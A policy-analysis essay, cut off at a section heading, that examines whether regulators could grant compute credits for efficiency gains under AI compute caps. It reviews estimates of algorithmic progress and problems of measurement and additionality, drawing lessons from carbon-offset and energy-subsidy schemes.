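*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of the yearly rate. As Tadepalli summarises it in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the computing needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a gain of about 2.7 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites a 2024 study for its figure of roughly 2 to 6 times a year.

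This approach has a weakness because it relies on models people happened to build. Newer models had both better methods and more compute, so the effects of the two are easy to confuse in a statistical analysis. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill, who argues that correcting for this might cut the total estimated gain by about a factor of ten.

The 2024 estimate implied that language models had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to rebuild that total from its parts by removing improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measuring how much more computing it then needed. Most of the individual gains were less than twofold, far too small to explain the total. They accounted for the rest largely by extrapolating their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the scale of 2023. At that scale, they attribute a 352-fold gain to the move from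 LSTMs to early Transformers, a 3.7-fold gain to a better division of computing between model size and data, and a 2.6-fold gain to improvements that work equally well at any scale. Together these make a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two changes that depend on scale account for just over ten of the nearly twelve doublings in that gain.

A small error in a slope would change the total a lot, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the extrapolation covers about six orders of magnitude. Tadepalli cites the same paper for a total of 6,930, presumably from an earlier version. The gain from improvements that work at any scale is about 2.6 in both sources. That figure depends much less on extrapolation, though the experiments left out data and tokenizers and included no methods after 2023.

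Gundlach and colleagues think total algorithmic progress for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP could have been only about 20-fold, which is less than chips improve in a decade. The rate of progress also depends on the reference method. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models appears to gain 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but its gain over an ordinary Transformer is always twofold, so the yearly growth is zero.

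This also casts doubt on the common practice of multiplying the growth rates of hardware, spending and algorithms, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) does to get effective compute that grows about tenfold a year. Multiplying them assumes that the algorithmic gain would be the same at any level of compute. If much of the past gain came from larger runs, a developer whose compute stopped growing would gain less from algorithms. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because their runs were getting larger. Under a long-term limit, they might look for methods that get more out of small runs. If so, the historical rate at small scale would underestimate the gain under a limit.

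### Estimates from test scores

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) use finished models to estimate efficiency gains. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale of capability. To measure how much extra computing raises capability, they compared models of different sizes within families of Meta models that shared a training recipe. On average, multiplying computing by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 points. Among leading models, capability rose by 0.297 points a year beyond what their computing explains. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and raising e to the result gives about 6, so the computing needed for a given capability fell roughly sixfold a year.

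That figure depends heavily on the family that supplies the slope:

| Model family | Yearly gain | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. They warn that the rate could differ between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP. They didn't have enough data to test this, so they assumed it was the same.

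*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) separates the progress that all developers share from the advantages of particular companies, using data on 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, shared progress raised efficiency by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last parts of that period, or very roughly 3.5 times a year. On a hard mathematics test, the factor was 11 over the same period.

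Individual models differ by more than this. After adjusting for compute, date and developer, Mertens and colleagues find that a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. A developer could therefore show a large gain just by choosing one of its less efficient old models as the baseline. Among major developers, the least compute any model needed to reach one fixed score fell 50-fold. With small developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold.

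### Falling prices

Other estimates concern the price of running models. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests. That price fell 13-fold a year overall, 7- to 10-fold for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. It fell fastest when a level of performance was new, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year after two years. One possible reason is that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until others catch up.

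A price reflects chips, profit margins and competition as well as computing operations, so a company can lower its price by cutting its margin without saving any computing. Pplware's Portuguese news report *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* points out that the estimate also assumes users always switch to the cheapest model. Epoch warns that developers may train models specifically for the tests.

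*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tries to isolate how much of the fall in AI prices comes from better algorithms. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. The paper then considers only open-weight models, because any company can host them and competition should keep margins thin. After it also removes the effect of falling hardware prices, the remaining decline is about a factor of 3 per year. For GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Tadepalli gives this factor as 3.2, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

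Prices also fall at very different rates for different levels of performance. In *The Price of Progress*, the price for the highest band of GPQA scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, and the price for the lowest band by a factor of 1.7. An older estimate by Epoch AI, based on prices per token, ranged from a factor of 9 to a factor of 900 a year. Prices per token exaggerate the savings because newer models often write many more tokens to answer the same question.

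Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, shows that the size of the gain depends heavily on the unit. The price of the same models fell by about 10% a year, while prices adjusted for quality fell by about half. The price of a completed task didn't fall in the period Zhu could measure, because reasoning models use so many more tokens. When Zhu removed tests whose questions had probably leaked into training data, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the yearly rate shifted by a factor of about 1.6. A test that ranks models reliably can therefore still be too unreliable to determine a credit.

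| Estimate | What falls | For the same | Yearly factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training operations | Performance at predicting text | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Pre-training operations, compared with an LSTM at growing scale | Performance at predicting text | 2.1 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Training operations | Combined score on many tests | 6 (1 to 50) |
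| Mertens and colleagues | Training operations, shared progress only | MMLU-Pro score | about 3.5 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of inference, without hardware and competition | Test score | about 3 |
| Zhu | Price of inference | Quality of model | 2.1 |
| Roodman and Bye | Price of inference | Test score | 13 |

Tadepalli pools four estimates, giving inference half the weight, and gets a 2.5-fold gain per year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. One of the four estimates counts only improvements that work at any scale, and it is about 1.1. The average is reasonable for Tadepalli's purpose, which is to model how AI might speed up AI research, but a regulator can't use it to calculate a credit, because a limit applies to one quantity. If the limit is on training operations, the first four rows are relevant. The 13-fold fall in price could occur with a much smaller saving in operations.

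### Which computing to count

Developers can train a model less and have it produce longer answers, or do the reverse. Tadepalli cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much compute for training can cut the compute for each answer about tenfold. Suppose training and a year of answers each take 50 units of compute. If training compute rises tenfold, the low end of that range, training takes 500 units and the answers take 5. A scheme that measured only inference would record a tenfold gain, although total compute had risen from 100 units to 505.

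Reasoning models, by contrast, gain capability by using much more computing to answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to these models was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. *The Price of Progress* reports that the cost of running the most capable ones has grown by 3 to 18 times a year. A scheme could count the computing for training and answering together, but the result would depend on how many questions users ask.

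Distillation raises a similar problem. A distilled model can look extremely efficient because the compute for its own training run doesn't include what went into its teacher, the stronger model it learns from. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models from their data for this reason. A credit scheme would have to count some of the teacher's compute toward the distilled model, and if one teacher trains twenty small models, it isn't obvious how much to assign to each.

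The gain from better data is also hard to quantify. Gundlach and colleagues cite a claim that one carefully filtered dataset gave a tenfold gain, though most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other. They left data out of their total because they considered the evidence too uncertain. Josephson's team held the data fixed. They also excluded reinforcement learning and other later training, so their results miss the same gains that a log-perplexity limit does.

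Some improvements save time and energy without changing the number of operations. FlashAttention, for example, arranges calculations so that a chip spends less time moving data. Counting operations also misses some hardware gains. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the group's research, includes an estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing capacity of its chips grew 2.6-fold. Unlike the second figure, the first accounts for memory and the connections between chips.

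### Fixing the scale and the test in advance

Suppose a developer has a budget of 100 units, equal to 10²⁵ FLOP, and switches to method B. B's gain is 3 when measured at 10²¹ FLOP, which would earn a credit of 66.7 units. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain is 19 and the credit is 94.7 units. If the developer uses its budget for ten thousand runs of 10²¹ FLOP each, it saves only 66.7 units, so a credit based on the larger gain would be 28 units too high.

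The error is much worse if the regulator deducts gains from the budget. Under a cap of 100 units of effective compute, a measured gain of 3 lets the developer use 33.3 units of operations. If the developer uses them all in one run, method B produces a model that would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP to train with the old method, ten times the cap. If the regulator had measured the gain at 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer could have used only 5.3 units.

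Developers would therefore want a large test when they apply for credit and a small one when they face a deduction. The regulator has to choose the scale, the test and the reference method before anyone knows the results. It also has to specify which method gets the stated amount of computing, since that choice alone changed B's gain from 19 to 39.

A crediting scheme should also measure all of a developer's improvements together. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with small models, multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the combined improvements achieved only 7.9-fold. Crediting each improvement separately would count some of the same savings twice.

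Measuring B's gain directly at 10²⁵ FLOP would take the developer's whole compute budget, because someone would have to use the old method to train a 10²⁵ FLOP model that nobody needs. The alternative is to extrapolate from smaller runs. If the regulator could measure B's gain only at 10²¹ FLOP and misjudged the slope of B's curve by 5%, its estimate of the gain at 10²⁵ FLOP could be anywhere from 13 to 27.

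Josephson cites the researcher Tom Davidson's argument that developers already extrapolate successfully from small experiments. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at the leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of high-end chips. Both points seem right to me as far as they go, and together they support using a series of mid-sized runs rather than a single small test.

Many gains may be too small to measure with public test scores. Josephson quotes Amodei's remark that leading developers regularly find improvements of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. An improvement of 1.2 times would earn 16.7 units out of 100, but public test scores can't reliably detect it when two models from one company can differ 41-fold. Detecting it would take a controlled comparison, with models trained on the same data with and without the improvement and scored on the same test.

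## Additionality: which gains would have happened anyway

A regulator could measure an efficiency gain perfectly and still not know whether to credit it. In the running example, the regulator could confirm that the developer needs only 10 units in year 2, but not how many it would have used without the offer of a credit.

### A claim about cause

A reduction is additional if the credit caused it. To test this, the regulator would have to compare the same year with and without the credit on offer, but it can observe only one version.

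If B is the baseline, N is what the developer would use without a credit, and W is what it uses with one, then the credit is B − W, the additional reduction is N − W, and the over-crediting is B − N. With a fixed baseline of 100 units, and the earlier assumption that this developer would have got down to 12 anyway, using 10 units earns a credit of 90, of which 2 is additional reduction and 88 is over-crediting.

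People often confuse additionality with being below a baseline or with making a real reduction. A developer below its baseline has shown that W is smaller than B, but this gives no information about N. A reduction can also be real without being additional. An auditor might confirm from the meters that a developer performs far fewer operations, even though it would have performed equally few without the scheme.

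A gain does not have to be new to be additional. If a developer rebuilds its training software around a five-year-old method only because a credit makes the work worthwhile, the gain is additional. Multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's technique for compressing data in memory, was new when the company published it in May 2024, but the gain was not additional because no credit had prompted it.

### Four tests and four AI cases

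Since nobody can observe N, crediting schemes rely on indirect tests. These tests check whether the law already requires the action, whether it would be profitable without the credit, whether some other barrier (such as a lack of trained staff) blocks it, and whether comparable companies already do it. The table applies them to four ways an AI developer could become more efficient.

| Action | Not required by law | Not profitable without credit | Blocked by a barrier | Not common practice |
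| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buying the next generation of chips | Passes | Fails | Usually fails | Fails |
| Adopting a published method | Passes | Usually fails | Sometimes passes | Passes for early adopters only |
| Running a costly in-house research programme | Passes | Depends on cost and expected gain | Sometimes passes | Hard to tell, because rivals keep their research secret |
| Serving a smaller model to cut costs | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |

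The legal test excludes almost no efficiency gains, because AI laws don't usually prescribe chips or training methods. It becomes stricter if the developer is already under a cap. A developer that planned to use 130 units of compute but has a cap of 100 must save 30 units to do the same work, so arguably the law already requires those savings.

New chips can free room under a limit on electricity or spending, but not under a limit on operations. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) notes that hardware performance for the same cost doubles about every two years. A developer that replaces worn-out chips gets this gain anyway. Export controls prevent some developers from buying the newest chips, but an efficiency credit wouldn't remove that barrier. A barrier supports a claim of additionality only if the credit helps the developer overcome it.

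Developers often adopt each other's published methods. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists 17 innovations in the pre-training of DeepSeek-V3, only five of which came from DeepSeek. The common-practice test handles such cases awkwardly, because the first company to adopt a method passes and the tenth fails, although both may have adopted it for the same reason. A method can also become common practice quickly. Huxiu's *美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026), a Chinese account of an American group's visits to 14 AI and robotics labs, claims that multi-head latent attention spread through China's AI industry within a year.

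Serving a smaller model is the clearest example of a gain that would have happened anyway. RAND points out that leading American companies released smaller models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku while trying to get the most out of fixed computing budgets. They did this even though they had plenty of chips by Chinese standards and would earn no credit for it.

That leaves the in-house research programme as the best candidate for credit, and its case rests mostly on the profitability test.

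### Efficiency already pays

Compute is a major cost for AI developers, so most efficiency gains pay for themselves. A credit only matters for a gain that isn't quite worth pursuing without it.

Suppose a developer outside the limit is considering a research programme that would cost $22 million and save 20 units of compute. A unit costs $1 million, and a credit for one unit sells for $250,000. Without credits, the developer wouldn't spend $22 million to save $20 million. Credits add $5 million, which makes the programme worthwhile, so the saving is additional. If the programme cost $18 million, the developer would run it anyway. If it cost $26 million, the credits wouldn't be enough. Credits therefore change the decision only if the programme costs between $20 million and $25 million.

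A higher credit price would widen this range. At $1 million a credit, programmes costing up to $40 million would become worthwhile. But every developer that would have made the saving anyway would also get four times as much.

The profitability test is easy to get wrong because the regulator depends on the applicant's figures. If the developer in the example really pays $1.15 million per unit, the saving is worth $23 million and the $22 million programme pays for itself. By understating its computing costs by 13%, the developer could make a gain it would have made anyway look additional.

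Carbon markets have also had to judge which projects would have happened anyway. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations offset scheme, developers of projects in developing countries sold credits to polluters in rich countries. Renewable energy developers had to show that a project's expected rate of return was too low to justify investment without the credits, but high enough with them. Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) report in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* that applications often relied on subjective arguments or left out the underlying data. Even when the calculations were detailed, the authorities couldn't verify them. A forecast of what an AI research programme will discover would be even harder to check.

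According to Huxiu, several Chinese labs accept a change to their methods only if it raises efficiency by at least 20%. If that threshold reflects the cost of making a change, a credit worth a quarter of the computing saved would lower the threshold to about 15%. Only gains between 15% and 20% would then be additional.

### Whether scarcity makes developers more efficient

Some people think the history of US export controls shows that outside pressure can add more than a little to efficiency gains, though one might expect it to add little if developers already pursue every gain that pays. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argues that scarcity fosters innovation, and that the controls directly led Chinese companies to develop very efficient training methods.

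The best evidence for this is *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), in which DeepSeek's engineers explain how they trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the American export controls of October 2022, and its links to neighbouring chips carry 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. The engineers designed the model and its training to work around the slower links. Without the controls, they would probably have had faster chips and much less reason to do this work.

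DeepSeek had more ordinary reasons for other parts of the design. Multi-head latent attention cuts the memory needed per token to about 70 kilobytes, compared with 516 for Meta's largest LLaMA 3.1 model. Zhao and colleagues explain that models' demand for memory grows by more than 1,000% a year, while the capacity of fast memory grows by less than 50%. American developers face the same problem. DeepSeek also built its network with two layers of switches instead of three because this was cheaper.

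DeepSeek's history may also explain its efficiency gains. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* traces the company to its parent, the investment firm High-Flyer. In congressional testimony, Allen notes that algorithmic trading firms often run their own data centres and work intensively to make them faster, and he sees the same techniques in DeepSeek's models. A company with this background might have pursued efficiency gains under any export policy.

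RAND rejects the claim that the chip export controls backfired. It argues that DeepSeek's gains followed the industry's existing trend, and that the company had bought 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the controls began. The H800 also matched the restricted H100 in raw computing performance, so the shortage was milder than it looked. Scarcity also holds developers back, because with fewer chips they can run fewer experiments. RAND adds that if less computing power led to better innovation, poorly equipped start-ups would lead the field.

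RAND's last argument is incomplete, because scarcity could make a developer more efficient and still leave it behind if the gains don't make up for the missing chips. But the rest of RAND's case seems right, and it means nobody can say how much of DeepSeek's efficiency came from the controls.

Evidence on Chinese developers as a group has similar gaps. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted research papers on topics such as model compression and efficient training. After October 2022, the number from Chinese institutions rose relative to the number from American ones. However, these are raw counts, so the relative rise could reflect faster growth in Chinese AI research overall. The data also start in 2022, leaving only two quarters before the baseline quarter in which to detect an earlier trend.

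Huxiu makes the boldest claim, that Chinese labs get 4 to 7 times as much capability from a unit of compute as scaling laws predict. This figure is a residual, so distillation, undercounted chips or anything else that helped Chinese models would look like efficiency. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an estimate that remote access to foreign data centres provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing, and smuggled chips another fifth. If Huxiu's figure missed both sources, the advantage would fall to roughly 2 to 4 times.

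The November 2026 controls on remote access may provide a better test, because they started on a known date and affect some developers much more than others. So far, news reports have been about delays. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot, another Chinese developer, who said that the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. But American companies are also cracking down on distillation, so it will be hard to tell the two effects apart.

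Even if export controls caused all of DeepSeek's efficiency gains, this would be weak evidence for efficiency credits. DeepSeek was responding to a limit, and its only reward was the value of the efficiency itself. A developer under a compute cap has the same motive even without a credit. To decide whether a gain is additional, the regulator has to compare the cap plus credits with the cap alone. The more innovation the cap causes by itself, the less the credit can add. A credit also lets the developer use more compute, which reduces the scarcity that encourages innovation.

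### What a strict cap would have prevented

How much developers would discover under a cap alone depends partly on how much computing discoveries take. Barnett's study lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, and uses the original papers to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was.

A cap as low as the compute used to train GPT-2 would have allowed about half of the innovations, as would a limit of eight H100 chips. The experiments behind the original Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Those behind multi-head latent attention took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 4,000 times as much.

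The type of cap matters because nine of the 36 innovations needed hardly any operations. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so nobody had to train a whole model to check that they worked. But some needed many chips at once, including a technique for splitting up a training run that was developed on hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s. A cap on hardware would have stopped that work even though a cap on operations would have allowed it.

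Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The study's limitations could bias this conclusion either way. Published papers leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at scale, so the innovations probably needed more compute than the papers show. But researchers with less compute would also have used it more carefully. Barnett doesn't estimate how valuable each innovation was, so the half that a cap would have blocked could account for most of the gains. The compute used to develop new innovations has grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding those that needed hardly any. If this continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and a cap at GPT-2's level would block far more than half of new innovations.

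All 36 innovations happened without an efficiency credit, and many would have happened even under a strict cap. N in the formula keeps falling whether or not the regulator offers credit. The case for credit is strongest for innovations that a cap would block, since extra computing might make the experiments behind them possible. But the developer needs that computing before it makes the discovery, and an efficiency credit arrives afterwards.

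### Two errors and three developers

A regulator that has to guess N will sometimes credit a reduction that would have happened anyway, and sometimes refuse credit for a reduction that then never happens. Wrongly granted credits let developers inside the cap use more computing, so total use rises. If the regulator wrongly refuses credit, total use stays the same, but a developer inside the cap has to make a saving that someone else could have made more cheaply.

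Stricter tests reduce over-crediting but increase wrongful refusals. If the limit exists to prevent a serious harm, the regulator should accept many wrongful refusals, because they waste money without weakening the limit.

Voluntary schemes have a further problem. Suppose three developers outside the cap can choose whether to join a crediting scheme. Each used 100 units last year, so the regulator gives each a baseline of 100. A developer that joins earns credits if it uses less than its baseline and must buy credits if it uses more. Developer A is already switching to a better method and will use 70 units whether or not it joins. B would use 100 but could cut this to 80 at a modest cost. C is growing and would use 130 but could cheaply cut this to 105.

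| Developer | Use without the scheme | Use if it joins | Does it join? | Credits | Additional reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70 | 70 | Yes | 30 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 80 | Yes | 20 | 20 |
| C | 130 | 105 | No | 0 | 0 |

C stays out because it would have to pay for its cut and also buy five credits. The scheme issues 50 credits for 20 units of additional reductions. The three developers now use 280 units instead of 300, but the buyers of the credits use 50 more, so total use is 30 units higher than without the scheme.

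The baselines in this example are correct on average, since they sum to the 300 units the three developers would have used without the scheme. If all three had to take part, A and B would together earn 50 credits, C would owe five, and the net 45 credits would match 45 units of real reductions. When entry is voluntary, the same baselines cause over-crediting, because the developers whose baselines are too generous join and those whose baselines are too tight stay away. Economists call this self-selection, or adverse selection.

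AI developers would be well placed to select themselves in this way, because they know whether their next model will be smaller and which new methods have worked in their experiments, and the regulator usually doesn't.

### Power plants that chose to join

The US Acid Rain Program is a real version of this example. From 1995 it limited sulphur dioxide emissions from 263 large, dirty generating units at power plants. Many other units didn't have to comply until 2000, but some could join early and receive tradable allowances based on their past emissions. Montero (1999), in *Voluntary Compliance with Market-Based Environmental Policy*, compared the units that joined with those that could have joined but didn't.

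Of the 620 eligible units, 182 joined the scheme. Their combined emissions fell from 1.38 million tons in 1985 to 0.97 million in 1993, before the scheme could have had much effect. Emissions from the eligible units that stayed out rose from 2.1 million tons to 2.5 million over the same years. The early reductions happened mainly because rail transport had become much cheaper, so power plants in the Midwest could afford low-sulphur coal from Wyoming.

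Montero used each unit's 1993 emissions, distance from the Wyoming coalfields and other characteristics to estimate that the joiners would have emitted about 1,079,000 tons in 1995 without the scheme (N). They received allowances for 1,329,000 tons (B) and emitted 853,000 (W), which left them 476,000 spare allowances. About 226,000 of these came from additional reductions (95% interval 74,000 to 378,000) and 250,000 from generous baselines.

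The generous baselines also help to explain who joined. An increase of one standard deviation in excess allowances raised an otherwise average coal-fired unit's predicted chance of joining from 32% to 84%. Units that could cut emissions cheaply were also more likely to join, so the scheme did attract some units like developer B.

Montero estimates that the provision's costs exceeded its benefits by about $2 million, with an interval from a loss of $25 million to a gain of $21 million. This assumes that each ton of sulphur dioxide does $300 of damage. Under the government's much higher damage estimate, the loss would be several hundred million dollars.

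The regulators had tried to prevent this. After environmental groups complained, they tightened the rules by basing each unit's allowances on the lowest of four emission rates. But the rules still relied on data from several years before 1995, and the coal market changed in the meantime. The joiners' emissions fell by 29% in the eight years to 1993. In the running example, a typical AI developer's computing needs for a given task fall by 67% in a single year, so an old baseline would become too generous much faster.

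### Wind farms that were already profitable

Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a project could receive credits only after a national authority, an independent evaluator and the scheme's executive board all agreed that it was additional. Calel and colleagues tested how well this screening worked using data on 1,346 wind farms built in India between 1992 and 2013, of which 476 were approved for credits.

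The researchers looked for pairs of wind farms built in the same state and year, one with credits and one without, instead of trying to estimate each farm's profits. If the farm with credits was larger, had a windier site and was closer to the grid, it should have been more profitable. Since the worse project went ahead without help, the better one very likely would have as well. For example, a 91.8-megawatt farm at Jangi received credits, while another company built a 7.5-megawatt farm ten miles away that same year without any. The smaller farm had less wind and was three miles further from a substation.

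By this test, 257 of the 476 farms would very likely have gone ahead anyway, and they accounted for 52% of the credits approved for Indian wind power. This is a minimum, because the method only catches the most obvious cases. Unlike the industrial-gas projects that manipulated their baselines, these farms did produce clean electricity. But if polluters used all the credits, the world emitted 28 million tonnes more carbon dioxide. To make up for this, each credit for the remaining farms would have had to stand for a cut of 2.12 tonnes instead of one.

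Calel and colleagues found that a lottery would have given fewer credits to the obviously profitable wind farms than the approval process did. They think one reason is that the Indian authorities favoured large projects on good sites, which needed support least. A regulator that picked the most promising AI research programmes would risk the same mistake. VoxDev notes that the Paris Agreement and new schemes in China and India still allow offset trading under similar rules.

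An AI regulator could borrow the method. Some training techniques save more compute at larger scales. If a small developer adopted such a technique without a credit, a larger developer with similar chips and staff would very likely have done the same, so the regulator could refuse the larger developer's claim. Comparing AI developers would be much harder than comparing wind farms, though, because AI developers keep most of their costs and methods secret.

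### Households that would have bought anyway

The Indian study shows which projects didn't need credits, but not how participants respond to a larger reward. A programme in Mexico provides evidence on this. Between 2009 and 2012, the government paid households about $170, $110 or $30 to replace old refrigerators and air conditioners with more efficient ones. The amount depended on the household's past electricity use.

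*Free Riders and the High Cost of Energy-Efficiency Subsidies* (Boomhower and Davis, 2013) compared households just above and just below the thresholds for these payments. Someone who used 499 kilowatt-hours a month is much like someone who used 501, except that the programme offered them different amounts. This design, called regression discontinuity, gives a credible estimate of the extra money's effect. When the payment for an air conditioner rose from $110 to $170, participation rose by only 21%. More than three-quarters of those who received the larger payment would therefore have taken part for the smaller one.

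It is less certain how many participants would have bought a new appliance with no payment, because the comparison at the thresholds doesn't measure this directly and the answer depends more on assumptions. Boomhower and Davis put the share at about a third in the 2013 draft of *A credible approach for measuring inframarginal participation in energy efficiency programs*, and at about half in the published version (2014).

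Houde and Aldy (2017), in *Consumers’ Response to State Energy Efficient Appliance Rebate Programs*, found that 70% of the people who claimed a US state rebate for an energy-efficient appliance would have bought the appliance anyway, and that another 15% to 20% had only delayed their purchase by a few weeks. AI developers could similarly hold back an efficiency improvement until a crediting scheme opened. Their measured efficiency would then jump just after the scheme began, and the jump would look like a response to the credit.

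A regulator could build thresholds into an AI scheme and measure its effect as Boomhower and Davis did, by comparing participants just above a threshold with those just below it. But they had billing records for more than 25 million households, and only a small number of companies train frontier models, so the regulator would learn little from the comparison.

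## Fixed base years and frozen reference points

The simplest baseline is the developer's own compute use in a chosen year, called the base year. A regulator can look up this figure, whereas it can't observe how much compute the developer would have used without a credit. The regulator may scale the figure down, say to 85%, so that the first part of any saving earns no credit.

With a fixed base year, developers know the baseline before they decide what to invest in. An auditor checks one year's records once and doesn't have to judge profit forecasts like those the authorities in the Indian wind-farm study could not assess. The figure is also hard to change later, so companies can't renegotiate it every year.

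"Past use", though, can mean either the total compute a developer used in the base year or the compute it used per task. Suppose the developer in the running example did one task with 100 units in year 0, and in year 2 it does 30 such tasks with 10 units each, for a total of 300. It is then 200 units over a baseline of total use. But under a per-task baseline, the 30 tasks would have needed 3,000 units, so the developer earns credit for saving 2,700, nine times the compute it uses.

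A baseline of total use would rarely give AI developers credit, because their use grows so fast. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, estimates that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. A developer whose total use grew at that rate would need 1,600 to 2,500 units by year 2, against a baseline of 100. Credits would go mainly to developers that were shrinking. A scheme meant to reward efficiency therefore needs a per-task baseline, which the running example uses.

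### How much of the credit beats the field

In the running example, a year-0 baseline earns the developer 90 units of credit in year 2. Only 1.1 of those units, or about 1.2%, come from being more efficient than a typical developer.

Scaling the baseline down hardly helps. At 85% of base-year use, the credit is 75 units, and 1.5% of it comes from efficiency gains beyond the field's. To remove the windfall, the regulator would have to scale the baseline to 11% of base-year use in year 2 and 3.7% in year 3.

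The same baseline works much better in an industry that improves slowly. In the table, the developer always needs 10% less compute than a typical developer in the same year, and only the field's rate of progress varies.

| Field's yearly efficiency gain | Typical need in year 2 | This developer's need | Credit | Share that beats the field | Time until background progress is half the credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
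| 1.02 times | 96.1 | 86.5 | 13.5 | 71% | 4.8 years |
| 1.04 times | 92.5 | 83.2 | 16.8 | 55% | 2.4 years |
| 1.41 times | 50 | 45 | 55 | 9% | 3 months |
| 3 times | 11.1 | 10 | 90 | 1.2% | 1 month |

If the field becomes r times as efficient each year, the share of credit that comes from beating the field is 0.1/(rᵗ − 0.9) after t years. The second row is close to the rate at which emissions fell at the power plants that later joined the Acid Rain Program. The third is a doubling every two years, RAND's figure for AI hardware. In an industry that improves by 2% a year, 31% of the credit would still come from beating the field after a decade. In AI, background progress accounts for most of the credit within about a month.

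The result for AI depends on which estimate of progress is right, but even at Gundlach and colleagues' 2.1 times a year, the share in year 2 is only 2.8%. It rises to 32% if progress is just 1.1 times a year, which is roughly the rate for improvements that work at any scale. So a base year might be tolerable for developers that only do small training runs, but compute limits aren't meant for those developers.

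### Past waste, padding and newcomers

A base year also treats equally efficient developers differently. Suppose three developers all need 10 units for the task in year 2. In year 0, the first needed 100, which was typical, the second needed 200 because it had neglected its software, and the third needed only 40 because it had adopted better methods early. They earn credits of 90, 190 and 30, so the least efficient developer in year 0 gets the most. The real differences could be larger, since Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap between efficient and inefficient models.

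Developers who know in advance which year will set the baseline have a reason to use more compute in that year. At the earlier prices of $1 million per unit of compute and $250,000 per credit, a developer that wastes 20 units on its year-0 task spends $20 million and raises its baseline to 120 units per task. If it does 30 tasks in year 2, the higher baseline earns it 600 extra credits, worth $150 million. It could also raise the baseline at almost no cost by delaying a planned improvement from December of the base year to the following January. An auditor would find that the developer performed all the operations it reported.

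The usual remedy for padding is to pick a base year that ended before anyone expected the scheme. This works in slow-changing industries, but in AI it creates a bigger problem than it solves. If the regulator moves the base year back from year 0 to the year before, the typical developer's baseline rises from 100 units to 300. The change prevents 20 units of padding but adds 200 units of windfall.

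Developers founded after the base year have no record from that year. If the regulator gives them no baseline, they can't earn credits, and their older rivals have an advantage unrelated to efficiency. If it gives them the typical year-0 figure, a company founded in year 2 with ordinary methods receives 88.9 units on its first task. Using the newcomer's own first year would be fairer to its rivals, but the newcomer could inflate that year's figure, and an established company might set up a subsidiary to get a new baseline.

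### The Soviet collapse and the Kyoto Protocol

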